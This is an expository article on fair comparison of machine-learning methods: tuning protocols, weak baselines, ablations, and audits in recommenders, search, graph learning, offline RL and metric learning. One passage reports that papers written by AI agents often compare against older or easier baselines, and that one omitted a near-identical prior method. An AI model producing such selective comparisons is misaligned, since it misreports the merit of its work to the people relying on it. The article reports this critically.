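# Fair comparison of machine-learning algorithms: fixed architectures, published hyperparameter grids and shared selection procedures

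## What a comparison between learning algorithms is meant to show

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers who propose a new learning algorithm normally argue for it by running it and some older algorithms on the same problem and comparing the scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces this custom to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the American defence research agency, wanted to know whether the projects it funded were making progress. DARPA settled on shared problems with public training data and unseen evaluation data. Beating the best published score has since become the main way to justify a new algorithm.

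The ranking of the methods matters more than their scores. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, accuracies do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but rankings mostly do. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot to match ImageNet, the field's best-known image collection, only in size. They trained the main ImageNet-era networks on it from scratch and got the same ranking as on ImageNet. If rankings are the result that carries over, an unfair comparison is harmful because it distorts them.

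### A small example

MNIST is a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, and the task is to identify the digit in each image. Current methods get about 99.87% right, so researchers no longer learn much from it, but it is easy to picture. Suppose a researcher has 70,000 such images, each labelled with the correct digit.

The researcher's program is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic containing many adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. Training feeds the network batches of labelled images and, after each batch, nudges the weights in the direction that reduces the errors. The network's architecture is its layers, their sizes and how they connect. A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher chooses before or outside training, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each nudge. Some writers, including Lones in *How to avoid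 machine learning pitfalls* (2021), count the architecture as a hyperparameter. Keeping the two separate helps when judging comparisons, because papers tend to credit a gain to the architecture when it may have come from the settings.

A configuration is one choice of values for all the hyperparameters. The search space is the set of configurations that the researcher is willing to try. A grid is a search space made up of every combination of a few listed values for each hyperparameter. For example, three learning rates and two batch sizes give a grid of six configurations. The tuning budget is the number of configurations tried, or the computation used to try them.

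The researcher first splits the images into three sets. The network learns from the training set of, say, 50,000 images. Another 10,000 form the validation set, which the researcher uses to choose between configurations. The last 10,000 form the test set, which should be used only to estimate final performance. Lones explains that the validation set is necessary because if test scores guide the choice of the next configuration, the test set becomes an implicit part of training and is no longer an independent measure. Test-tuning means choosing hyperparameters by the same test score that the paper reports.

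The selection rule determines which trained network the paper reports, for instance "the configuration with the highest validation accuracy". It may also choose among checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved partway through training. The search space, search method, tuning budget and selection rule together make up the tuning protocol.

The last factor is the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the images. A different seed gives a somewhat different score. Scores may differ even between runs with the same seed, because parallel hardware can add numbers in a varying order and seeding does not prevent this, according to the guide *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026).

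### The claim in a results table

The researcher now proposes adding shortcut connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and merge it back in further on. The baseline, the existing method to beat, is the same network without shortcuts. In the paper's table (with numbers invented for illustration), the plain network classifies 98.2% of test images correctly and the new one 98.6%, a difference of 40 images.

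Such a table is used to claim that method A scores higher than method B and that the named change is the reason. These two claims need different evidence.

The first half is a matter of measurement. For a trained network f and n test images, the measured error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its correct digit, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The quantity of interest is R(f), the average error over all the images that the same source could produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for reading R̂ as an estimate of R: the evaluation data are independent of the models, they are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. Under these conditions, they write, a benchmark can even support the inference that one algorithm or architecture leads to lower error than its competitors on that problem.

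That last step is too quick unless the two networks differ only in the architecture. The conditions concern trained networks, and a trained network is the joint product of a design, a dataset, a tuning protocol and a seed. Suppose the researcher tried twenty configurations for the shortcut network and ran the plain one at default settings. Suppose also that the plain network, given the same twenty attempts, would have reached 98.5%. Then the reported gain splits in two:

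98.6 − 98.2 = (98.6 − 98.5) + (98.5 − 98.2)

The shortcuts account for the first bracket, 0.1 points. Tuning accounts for the second, 0.3 points, which any other researcher could have gained without the new idea. The published table shows only the total of 0.4 points.

For the word "because" to hold, the following have to match between the two rows:

- The images and the way they are split. Lones notes that different partitions of the same data can account for small differences, and different datasets for large ones.
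- Preprocessing and augmentation. A network that also trains on shifted copies of each digit has more to learn from.
- The architecture apart from the named change, including its size. If the shortcuts bring extra weights with them, the gain may come from the weights.
- The training recipe, meaning the rule for updating the weights and the number of passes through the data.
- The tuning protocol, including the selection rule.
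- The code that computes the score. Liao, Taori and colleagues, in *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), a review of 107 survey papers on evaluation, give a case from machine translation. Settings that papers often leave out can move the standard score by as much as 1.8 points, while 0.14 points separated first from second place on one leaderboard.
- The number of seeds, and the way the paper combines their results.

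Most of these are easy to state and merely tedious to arrange. Tuning is harder, since two methods may not even have the same hyperparameters. The operations researcher John Hooker (1995) raised this problem in *Testing Heuristics*, where he asked how much adjustment of a rival's code would match the adjustment of one's own, and found "no answer in sight".

### Three questions that one table can blur

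Readers bring at least three questions to a results table, and a fair design for one may be a poor design for another.

A hospital or company choosing software wants to know which complete system scores higher, because it will use the whole system. For that purpose, the shortcut network can keep its better tuning, its shifted images and any other improvements its makers added, provided the test is sound.

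A researcher deciding what to build on wants to know which component of a system caused its gain. Hooker argued that contests between finished systems cannot show this, because each system combines every clever device its authors know. He proposed controlled experiments instead, and took his example from programs that check whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once. Such a program picks a variable, tries it as true and then as false, and repeats. To find out whether the rule for picking variables matters, a researcher can compare programs that are identical except for that rule. One study also tested two explanations of why some rules work better. Its experiments refuted the first and were consistent with the second. By the usual norms the study contributed nothing, because its plain code ran slower than the best published programs. Hooker thought those norms confused research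 with development, and that competitive testing suits only development.

The third question is which method is easier to use well. Suppose both networks reach 98.6% accuracy at their best, but the plain one gets there at only two of twenty learning rates and the shortcut network at fifteen. Someone with time to try three of those learning rates at random would find a good one about 28% of the time with the plain network and about 99% of the time with the shortcut network. A table of best scores would not show this advantage. It is also distinct from higher accuracy, so a paper needs separate evidence for each.

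### Gains credited to the wrong cause

The best-known complaint about blurring these questions is *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018). It describes four patterns: passing off speculation as explanation, failing to identify the sources of empirical gains, using mathematics to impress rather than clarify, and misusing language.

The second pattern is the one that bears on comparisons. Reviewers prize technical novelty, so authors propose complicated models, but improvements often come from a better formulation of the problem, cleaner data, optimisation tricks or extensive tuning. When a paper proposes several changes without testing them separately, one of them may account for the whole gain. Lipton and Steinhardt observe that such a paper looks like more work than it is, because the author has added ideas but skipped the experiments that would show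 which ones helped. Readers then copy all the changes, believing that all are necessary. Lipton and Steinhardt's leading example is a 2018 study by Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, in which a well-tuned older language model, the LSTM, beat a series of supposedly better designs. They mention similar trouble with image-generating networks known as GANs.

They preferred examples from their own papers and from established researchers, and said they were not giving a full or balanced view of the field. The paper therefore shows that the pattern occurs in prominent work, but does not estimate how often.

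Mismatched comparisons still occur. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) describes a detector of faked video with an added component that analyses image frequencies. The researchers at first attributed a performance gap to architecture, but matching the training recipe removed most of it. Two of the three other factors (data, network size and augmentation) were also mismatched, and either mismatch alone would have reversed the headline result. Of the eight defects the team found in its own experiment, four worked against the hypothesis under test, and fixing them recovered more than the effect the team was trying to measure.

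### Taking a method apart

The standard way to find the source of a gain is an ablation study, in which researchers remove one component at a time and measure the effect. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* also describes two variants. Researchers can add components to the baseline one by one, or they can replace a component with a simpler counterpart. The guide describes replacement as the most rigorous design where such a counterpart exists.

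Removing parts one at a time can mislead when the parts interact. In the digits example, suppose the new method combines shortcuts with shifted training images. If either one alone raises accuracy from 98.2% to 98.6%, and both together do no better, then removing either one leaves accuracy unchanged, and a reader could wrongly conclude that neither matters. If the two help only in combination, removing either one lowers accuracy by the full 0.4 points, so their apparent contributions add up to twice the actual gain. Adding the parts one at a time is no better in this second case, because the whole gain appears to come from whichever part is added last.

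With two components, four runs cover every combination and resolve this. Each additional component doubles the number of runs. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components and ran eight chosen combinations out of the sixteen possible. Those eight were enough to separate each component's own effect from the effects of pairs.

An ablation can also mislead if the researcher chose the learning rate for the full system and kept it for the stripped-down versions. Part of the drop in performance may then come from a learning rate that suits them poorly, not from the missing component. Even without this problem, an ablation supports conclusions only about the benchmark on which the researcher ran it.

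Lipton and Steinhardt themselves called ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding a method, and sometimes impractical given the computation it takes. Checking robustness to other settings or datasets, and examining which examples a model gets wrong, can be as informative. Readers of their drafts objected that a faster, messier process may produce more progress overall. For example, the 2012 paper that made deep networks famous on ImageNet combined several techniques without ablations, and later work found some of them unnecessary. But the results were so strong, and the experiments took so much computation, that waiting for ablations might not have been worth it. Lipton and Steinhardt granted the point and replied that in many cases the extra work takes a few days. That seems right for a network that trains in an hour, but much less obviously so for one that takes weeks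 on a large cluster.

### Why authors skip the work

Lipton and Steinhardt speculated about the causes. They suspected that people in the field had come to accept weak arguments when the results were strong. The field had grown quickly since about 2012, which left fewer experienced reviewers per paper, and newer reviewers may be more inclined to demand a novel architecture. A reviewer who rejects a flawed paper has no assurance that anyone will fix the flaw before the next conference. Press and investors also reward striking claims. Lipton and Steinhardt suggested that reviewers ask whether they would have accepted the paper if its authors had done a worse job. For example, a paper that gets an improvement from one simple idea and reports two others that failed should count for more than a paper that combines all three and reports the same improvement.

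In their 2018 position paper *Winner's Curse?*, D. Sculley, Jasper Snoek, Alex Wiltschko and Ali Rahimi argued that empirical rigour had not kept pace with the speed of empirical advance, and that this had slowed progress in places. The title refers to the tendency of winning bidders at auctions to have overestimated the prize. The paper focused on researchers' incentives. Conference acceptance often depends on beating the best existing result, so even honest researchers can produce biased comparisons, because they have a reason to tune their own method but not the baseline, where any improvement would shrink the reported gain.

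Later papers describe much the same structure. The position paper *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) observes that researchers rarely publish careful re-implementations of existing methods, because a novel method is much more likely to be accepted. Another, *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025), argues that conferences still lack robust processes for correcting published errors, seven years after Lipton and Steinhardt asked them to make room for critical writing. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) adds that automation lets researchers adapt faster to whatever reviewers reward.

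Changing what conferences reward is slow, but authors can already make their comparisons fairer in three ways. They can hold the architecture and training set-up fixed, so that the runs differ only in the change being tested. They can publish the hyperparameters they searched and the values they tried, so that readers can judge whether the baseline was tuned fairly. And they can tune and select every method by the same procedure, so that none gains an advantage from extra attempts or a more lenient rule for choosing which model to report.

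## Weak baselines and the progress they exaggerate

A new method can look good because its authors set up the old one poorly, usually unintentionally. A weak baseline is a comparison method that scores clearly below what existing methods could already reach on the same problem, so beating one is poor evidence for a new idea. The text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a baseline as the control in an experiment, and counts it as strong only if it was tuned with at least as much care and computation as the new method.

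### How a baseline ends up weak

Sometimes the baseline is poorly implemented. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) describes a recommender called CMN, which suggests items to users based on past choices. Its developers compared it with a nearest-neighbour method, which recommends items similar to those a user already likes, but left out a known correction that discounts similarities between items with very few users in common.

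More often, the baseline's code is correct but nobody tuned its settings. *FairPrep* (Schelter, He and colleagues, 2019) inspected the code of an earlier comparison of techniques for making automated decisions fairer, and found that the fairness techniques had been tuned but the ordinary classifiers had been left at their default settings.

Authors may also copy a baseline's score from an earlier paper instead of running the baseline themselves. That score may be low or come from a slightly different test. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers who train robot controllers in simulation have copied scores between versions of the same simulated environment, although the numbers are not comparable. Copying settings instead of scores is only a little better, since the best learning rate for one dataset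 may be bad for another.

Finally, a paper may leave a strong simple method out of its comparison. The CMN paper tested its method on Epinions, a collection of product ratings. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues added a method that recommends the same popular items to everyone, it put the hidden correct item among its first five suggestions 54% of the time, against 42% for CMN. According to *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), many papers written by AI agents also compare mainly with older or easier baselines. One such paper, on data cleaning, closely resembled an existing method called ShapleyPipe but neither cited it nor compared against it.

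### Steady gains, same best score

Suppose that in 2020 a well-tuned older method classifies 80.0% of a benchmark's test cases correctly. Over the next five years, five teams each publish a new idea, and each team compares it with a baseline of its own choosing. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Year | Baseline | New method | Reported gain | Best score known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 74.0 | 77.0 | +3.0 | 80.0 |
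| 2022 | 75.0 | 78.5 | +3.5 | 80.0 |
| 2023 | 73.5 | 77.5 | +4.0 | 80.0 |
| 2024 | 76.0 | 79.0 | +3.0 | 80.0 |
| 2025 | 75.5 | 78.0 | +2.5 | 80.0 |

Nobody has beaten the 2020 method, even though every number in the table can be accurate and every gain can be statistically significant. A reader who adds the gains to the first baseline gets 74 + 16 = 90% and wrongly concludes that the field is moving fast.

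The five ideas might still be useful if they raised the 80.0% method too. Researchers in document search call this additivity. It fails when several ideas rely on the same information. If all five help only with cases that the older method already gets right, adding them to that method does not improve it.

### Classifiers: large shares and small differences

The statistician David Hand made an early and much-discussed case that a field had overestimated its progress. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, picked ten datasets at random from a large collection of published results. For each he compared the lowest error rate he could find in the literature with that of linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936 that separates classes with straight boundaries. He then computed how much of the achievable improvement the old method delivered:

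share = (m₀ − m_L) / (m₀ − m_T)

Here m₀ is the error from always guessing the most common class, m_L is the error of the linear method and m_T is the lowest error found. On a dataset of image segments these were 0.760, 0.083 and 0.014, so the share was (0.760 − 0.083) / (0.760 − 0.014), or about 91%. Across the ten datasets the share ranged from 85% to 100%.

The same figures support a less gloomy reading. Out of 1,000 image segments, the linear method gets 83 wrong and the best method gets 14 wrong, about a sixth as many. Hand acknowledged this but doubted that such differences survive in practice. A bank may train a classifier to predict which customers will fall three months behind on repayments, then decide that four months is a better threshold. Applicants also change over time. Either change can easily erase a small advantage measured on the old data.

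Hand also warned that inventors test their own methods and know how to get the most out of them. Whether neural networks or a rival technique gives better results may depend on which one the tester knows better.

The replies were mixed. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, agreed that developers overhype new methods but said some of those methods are still important progress. Stine, in *Comment*, had expected more examples of complex models failing, which seems a fair complaint, since the case rests on ten datasets. Hand, in *Rejoinder*, accepted that there had been substantial advances but maintained that they were smaller in real use than people claimed.

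*Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) used language models to build simple baselines for 36 prediction tasks from studies in major scientific journals. The baselines matched or beat the published deep-learning method on 12 tasks, and the published method stayed ahead on the other 24. This is a serious problem for a third of the tasks, but it doesn't support a general conclusion about deep learning.

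### Document search: a decade without an upward trend

While Hand's argument was about the size of gains, researchers in document search asked whether gains accumulated at all. Their field suited the question because it has TREC, a yearly evaluation in which teams run search systems on shared collections of documents and queries. The collections stay available, so anyone can compare a new score with the best score from the original evaluation. The usual score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as relevant documents move towards the top of the results.

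The best-known audit is *Improvements that don't add up*, by Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009). *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a short version by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues from the same year, covers 108 papers from two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. The team recorded each paper's baseline and improved score and plotted them by year. Scores rose steadily for one task, finding the key web pages on a topic, but showed no upward trend for ordinary document search. Terrier, a free public search system, scored 0.248 on one of the TREC collections, higher than all but four of the results published since its release in 2005. The 108 papers also used 83 different variants of 11 basic collections, which made their results harder to compare.

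The weak baselines were real, but *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) showed that part of the stagnation in document search that other authors inferred from the audit came from comparing unlike conditions. A TREC query comes as a short title, sometimes with a longer description. The best original systems usually had the longer text, while many later papers used only the titles. When Kharazmi and colleagues compared titles with titles, papers had beaten the best original score more than once on every collection they replotted, and on two of the collections most papers had done so.

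Kharazmi and colleagues were more pessimistic about additivity than the original audit, which had found that improvements add up on average, though not always. They took 71 search systems from TREC and applied techniques that make the results more varied. One of the most favourable versions, which receive the query's true subtopics in advance, significantly improved 18 of 19 weak systems, 25 of 42 medium ones and 1 of 10 strong ones. Some of the other techniques made strong systems significantly worse. The strong systems could still have improved, since an ideal reordering of the same documents scored about 24% higher on average than the lists the techniques produced.

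Armstrong and colleagues proposed that a significant gain over a poor baseline should no longer be enough for publication. They also built a public database of scores and asked researchers to test new techniques on several search systems. They admitted that reviewers might reject papers outright if they took this seriously. Workshops and conference sessions on reproducibility followed, but practice changed less. In seven papers from 2010 to 2012 on diversifying search results, Kharazmi and colleagues found that 44% of the baselines were weak, 56% were medium and none were strong.

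Neural networks then revived the argument. Lin (2018) complained that search researchers compared their systems with hand-picked baselines, which he thought language-processing reviewers would be unlikely to accept. In *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, Yang, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2019) checked this complaint on 109 papers that used one TREC collection from 2004. The baseline in 36 papers (33%) scored below the median system of 2004. Only six papers (5.5%) beat the best system of that year, and the highest score in the set dated from 2009.

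Lin soon changed his mind about neural search, writing in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021) that a single year had brought a great deal of progress. The progress came from transformers, the design behind modern language models. Lin still found papers that compared neural methods only with weak baselines, as Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2021) note in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*. Weak baselines can persist while a field makes progress, so an audit of older papers is a poor guide to how well the next method will work.

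### Neural recommenders against tuned simple methods

The document-search audits mostly compared published numbers. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues reran the experiments, which gives stronger evidence. They went through four conference series from 2015 to 2018 and collected all 18 long papers that proposed a deep-learning method for producing a ranked list of recommendations. Where code or data were missing, they wrote to the authors and waited 30 days. They could reproduce seven of the papers.

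The comparison kept the original data, scoring and network settings for each of the seven neural methods. It added simple methods, such as nearest neighbours, and tuned each by trying 35 configurations. Six of the seven neural methods often performed worse than the simple methods. The seventh beat them but did not consistently beat a tuned linear model.

The margins varied, and on a collection of scientific articles they were small. CMN put the correct item in its top five 80.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% to 82.3% for the four personalised simple methods. The CMN paper had presented it as an improvement over the simple methods, but it did not outperform them on this dataset.

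Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues later extended the study to 26 papers from six conference series. They could reproduce 12, and they tried 50 configurations for each baseline. Simple, long-known approaches outperformed eight of the 12 neural methods. Once the team added non-neural learning methods to the comparison, only one of the 12 was clearly better, and only on one dataset. One of the added methods dated from 2019, after all the audited papers, so losing to it does not suggest carelessness. For another of the 12, the team could not reproduce the published scores even with the authors' help, and the reason remains unknown.

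The study suggests how weak baselines spread. NCF, a neural recommender from 2017, became the standard baseline for later neural methods, although tuned older methods matched or beat it. Later authors could then report progress by beating NCF. Long training times make the problem worse. On a popular dataset of film ratings, one training run took four hours for NCF and four minutes for a linear method that performed better. Trying fifty configurations would take more than eight days for NCF and a little over three hours for the linear method, so an author who uses NCF as a baseline has an obvious reason to borrow someone else's settings instead of tuning it.

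As a remedy, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues suggested evaluating every method under the same standardised conditions. The 12 reproducible papers had used 18 datasets and many ways of splitting them. The team also released its code, search ranges and final settings so later authors could use the tuned baselines directly.

### Graph learning in 2026

Most of these audits predate 2025, so they cannot show whether researchers have since fixed the problem. The largest recent count covers graph learning, in which the data consist of items and the links between them, such as papers that cite each other. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used a language model to extract 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers. Of the papers analysed, 67.1% gave at least one method a significantly worse result than another paper had already reported for it.

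That number sounds worse than it is, because a paper is counted if it has even one such result. Among individual results, the share was 16.8%. If each result independently had that chance of being outdated, a paper with six comparable results would have about a 67% chance of containing at least one outdated result.

What counts as "significantly" better depended on what the papers had reported. When both gave a standard deviation (the spread between repeated runs), Ritzert used Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between the two averages by its uncertainty:

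t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here x̄ is an average score, s its standard deviation and n the number of runs. Suppose one paper reports 80.0% for a baseline and an earlier paper reported 81.0%, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 over four runs. Then t is about 2.8, which exceeds the 5% threshold of about 2.4, so the difference is statistically significant. If the standard deviations were 1.0, t would be about 1.4 and the difference would not be significant.

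The rule was looser when information was missing. If only one paper gave a standard deviation, Ritzert treated the other score as exact and checked whether it fell outside the first paper's 95% confidence interval. If neither paper gave one, any difference counted, even 80.00 against 80.01. About a fifth of recent graph-learning papers report no standard deviations. Where papers did not state the number of runs, Ritzert assumed four. He also did not correct for the number of tests. If two results were equally good, chance would make the earlier one look significantly better about one time in 40, and a popular baseline has many earlier results that could look better this way.

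Incompatible protocols are a more serious worry. Ritzert matched methods by name, so "GCN", "GCN*" and "GCN (tuned)" all counted as the graph convolutional network, a standard baseline in which each item combines information from its neighbours. But one team's GCN may include shortcut connections or extra inputs that another's lacks, and papers may split the data differently. In those cases the scores come from different experiments, and the lower one may be sound. Ritzert required matching metrics, screened out outliers and excluded some results by hand, but wrote that compatibility is hard to judge even for people. A check on ten papers found that 99.2% of the extracted results were correct, though the system missed about a third of the results it should have found. This shows that the system copies numbers accurately, but it is weaker evidence that those numbers are comparable.

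The 67.1% is therefore best read as the share of papers that warrant a closer look. Some of the gaps are large. In 38.5% of the outdated cases, using the best earlier result would have closed at least half the gap between the baseline and the best method on that dataset. On one dataset of small proteins, a plain GCN matched the best known results, although the paper that introduced the dataset had reported a much lower score for the GCN. Outdated results were less common on a group of datasets with a well-kept public leaderboard, as one would expect if authors copy low numbers partly because they have nowhere to look up better ones.

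### Retuning every method

Leaderboards can show that a baseline's score is low, but not why. In September 2026, Omi and colleagues tuned the baselines themselves for offline policy learning, in which a program learns to control a robot or play a game from recordings, without practising. They trained 162,864 policies (the trained programs that choose the actions) with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, usually trying 200 configurations for each pair of algorithm and dataset. This took nearly a million hours of computing on graphics processors.

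Tuned versions of several algorithms scored much higher than the original code with the published settings, and the order of the algorithms changed. On 49 shared datasets, BCQ led IQL with the published settings but trailed it after tuning, so a paper that compared the two at those settings would have recommended the wrong one.

Default settings also did badly. Six algorithms using their library's defaults had a combined average of 0.47, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of scores, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the average of the recordings. Settings derived from other environments raised this to 0.70, and full tuning raised it to 0.93.

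Two features of the design probably enlarge these gaps. The recordings were not identical to those in the original papers, so the team sometimes had to take published settings from the most similar dataset. Part of the improvement may come from replacing these mismatched settings. The team also chose the best quarter of configurations by their scores and then reported the average of those same scores, which luck could have raised. As a check, the team retrained chosen configurations with five new seeds and got nearly the same averages and a very similar ranking.

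Even after tuning, the algorithm CQL came last on the robot-control datasets, and it did about as well as its original code with published settings. Plain imitation of the recordings, which earlier studies often ranked near the bottom, placed around the middle on those datasets. On Atari games, a version that imitates only the better recordings came first.

The choice of datasets also affects which method wins, so a comparison on a dozen datasets can pick the wrong one even after careful tuning. When Omi and colleagues drew random sets of 12 from their 57 robot-control datasets, 23.8% of the sets had a different winner from the full collection on both summary measures.

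### How far the audits generalise

Weak baselines are much more common in some fields than in others, which is partly why the audits do not support the conclusion that most claimed progress in machine learning is an artefact of them. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examined 76 articles that claimed to beat standard methods for solving the equations of fluid flow, and found that 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (2026) applied a matching definition to software that designs the shapes of mechanical parts, and found weak baselines in 8 of 28 claims (29%, 95% interval 13% to 49%). All eight compared speeds at unequal solution quality. The true rate may be higher, because many articles described the older software in too little detail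 for the auditors to judge its efficiency.

Auditors also tend to pick fields where someone already suspects a problem. Lin had complained about neural search before he and his colleagues counted papers, and Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues began from earlier reports that simple recommenders were beating neural ones. Researchers have also re-evaluated metric learning (teaching networks to judge how alike two images are), claimed speedups from new optimisers, and language models, again usually after someone had become suspicious. An audit that found nothing wrong would be harder to publish, so healthy fields are probably audited less. Kharazmi and colleagues mention speech recognition, where researchers charted steady improvements in accuracy over many years.

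Within a field, the better audits sampled papers systematically but could rerun only those with working code. Of the 26 recommender papers, 11 lost to baselines and 14 could not be tested. The failure rate is therefore between 42%, if all 14 would have held up, and 96%, if none would. The usual figure of 11 out of 12 is representative only if papers with working code are typical of the rest, and there is no strong reason to think they are or aren't.

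The recommender audits may also have undertuned the newer methods. They ran a fresh hyperparameter search for the simple methods but kept the original authors' settings for the neural ones. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues defended this because the original authors had chosen those settings for the same data, and left retuning the neural methods to later work. The defence is reasonable, but it assumes that the original authors searched well. Suppose a new method scores 82 and its baseline 79, and an auditor then tunes the baseline to 83. The published evidence no longer shows that the new method is better, but the claim could still be true, since the new method might reach 85 if tuned as carefully.

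Tuning everything, as Omi and colleagues did, deals with this but takes more computing resources than most groups have. Yang and colleagues used a less demanding test, adding five neural models, one at a time, to a well-tuned older search system and tuning each on held-out queries. Four brought no significant improvement. The fifth raised average precision from 0.303 to 0.315, a gain that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Training on a single graphics card took about a minute for that model and a few hours for each of the others.

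## Keeping the architecture and training set-up fixed

Careful tuning cannot make a comparison fair if the baseline runs on a weaker network than the new method. The usual remedy is to run both methods on the same network with the same training recipe. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A score depends on the network and the training recipe as well as on the method.
2. Changing the network or the recipe can move scores by as much as the gains that papers claim.
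3. If two methods share everything else, a difference in score too large to be chance comes from the methods.
4. The shared set-up suits both methods about equally well, and other reasonable set-ups would give a similar result.

Without premise 4, the comparison shows only which method is better on that network with that training set-up. When the architecture is the new idea, researchers cannot hold it fixed and often match the number of parameters instead. Metric learning is well suited to testing all four premises because several teams have rerun the same methods on different networks.

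### How the methods work

Metric learning trains a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images have embeddings close together. An image search engine can then find pictures like a given one by looking for the nearest embeddings. Researchers usually take a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs and train it further on a smaller collection. Papers often propose a new loss, the formula that measures how wrong the embeddings are and that training tries to reduce.

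The contrastive loss, from 2006, works on pairs of images. If d_p is the distance between two images of the same class and d_n the distance between two images of different classes, the loss is

L = [d_p − m_pos]₊ + [m_neg − d_n]₊

where [x]₊ is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The loss reaches zero once same-class images are closer than m_pos and different-class images are farther apart than m_neg. These thresholds apply to every pair, although some classes vary in appearance much more than others.

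The triplet loss compares distances instead. It takes an anchor image, a second image of the same class at distance d_ap, and an image of another class at distance d_an:

L = [d_ap − d_an + m]₊

Suppose two photographs of cardinals are 0.5 apart and a photograph of a sparrow is 0.9 from the first. With a margin m of 0.1, the loss is [0.5 − 0.9 + 0.1]₊ = 0, so this triplet has no effect on training. With a margin of 1, the loss is 0.6, so training keeps pushing the sparrow away even though it is already farther away than the second cardinal.

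Classification losses instead train the network to predict each image's class, using an extra layer of weights (the classifier) that researchers discard after training. CosFace and ArcFace, two losses from face recognition, are examples.

Most papers test on CUB200 (11,788 photographs of 200 bird species), Cars196 (16,185 photographs of 196 car models) and Stanford Online Products (SOP, 120,053 photographs of 22,634 products). Researchers train on half the classes and test on the other half, so the network has to group images from classes that were not in its training data. The usual score is the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class.

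### What changed along with the loss

By 2019, metric-learning papers often reported more than twice the accuracy of older methods. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that many of those papers had changed more than the loss function.

The most obvious difference between set-ups was the network. Before any metric learning, a pretrained GoogleNet scored 41.1% on CUB200, ResNet50 scored 48.7% and BN-Inception 51.1%. An author who trained a new loss on BN-Inception and compared it with a baseline score copied from a GoogleNet paper therefore started with a ten-point advantage.

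The size of this head start depends on how it is measured. In *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning*, Roth, Milbich and colleagues (2020) measured starting scores of 45.4% for GoogleNet, 48.8% for BN-Inception and 43.8% for ResNet50 on the same bird dataset. BN-Inception led GoogleNet by only 3.4 points, and ResNet50 started behind both. One likely reason these results differ from those of Musgrave and colleagues is that Roth and colleagues added an untrained final layer to each network, while Musgrave and colleagues compressed the existing output. Starting scores show that the networks are not interchangeable, but they are a poor guide to how much of a published gain comes from the network.

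It is better to compare two methods by training both on the same network. *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms* (Fehérvári, Ravichandran and Appalaraju, 2019) did this for the margin loss (a 2017 variant of the contrastive loss) and the slightly older N-pairs loss. Their published CUB200 scores were 63.6% and 45.4%, but the margin loss had used ResNet50 with 128-dimensional embeddings, while N-pairs had used GoogleNet with 64-dimensional ones. With ResNet50 and 64-dimensional embeddings for both, the scores were 59.6% and 56.1%, which reduced the gap from 18.2 points to 3.5.

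Embedding size is a confound too, since longer embeddings usually raise accuracy. Roth and colleagues found that short embeddings reduced accuracy more for some losses than for others, and that accuracy seemed to converge at 512 dimensions. Papers using ResNet50 typically used 128, which put some losses at a disadvantage.

Other changes were harder to spot. Most papers described resizing each image to 256 pixels, cutting out a random 227-pixel square and flipping half the images. Musgrave and colleagues read the published code and found that some recent papers also varied the size and shape of the crop, which gives the network more varied images and reduces overfitting. During training, the code for one 2019 paper froze the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. According to a comment in the code, this improved results on CUB200 by two points. The paper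 didn't mention the freezing, so a reader who reimplemented the method from the paper alone would have got worse results without knowing why.

### Fourteen methods on one network

Musgrave and colleagues then ran their own comparison of 13 losses, and also tested a version of one loss that selects informative pairs. Every method used a pretrained BN-Inception with frozen normalisation layers, embeddings of 128 numbers, the same cropping and batches of 32 images. The RMSprop optimiser updated the weights with a learning rate of one millionth.

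Only the settings specific to each loss, such as its margin, varied. The team tried 50 configurations per loss using Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to pick the next configuration. To score a configuration, they split the training classes into four parts and trained four networks, each on three parts, with a different part held out for validation. Most earlier papers had no validation set and chose models by test score, which is a separate fault. The team then made ten runs with the best configuration, joined the embeddings of the four networks in each run, and reported the average score.

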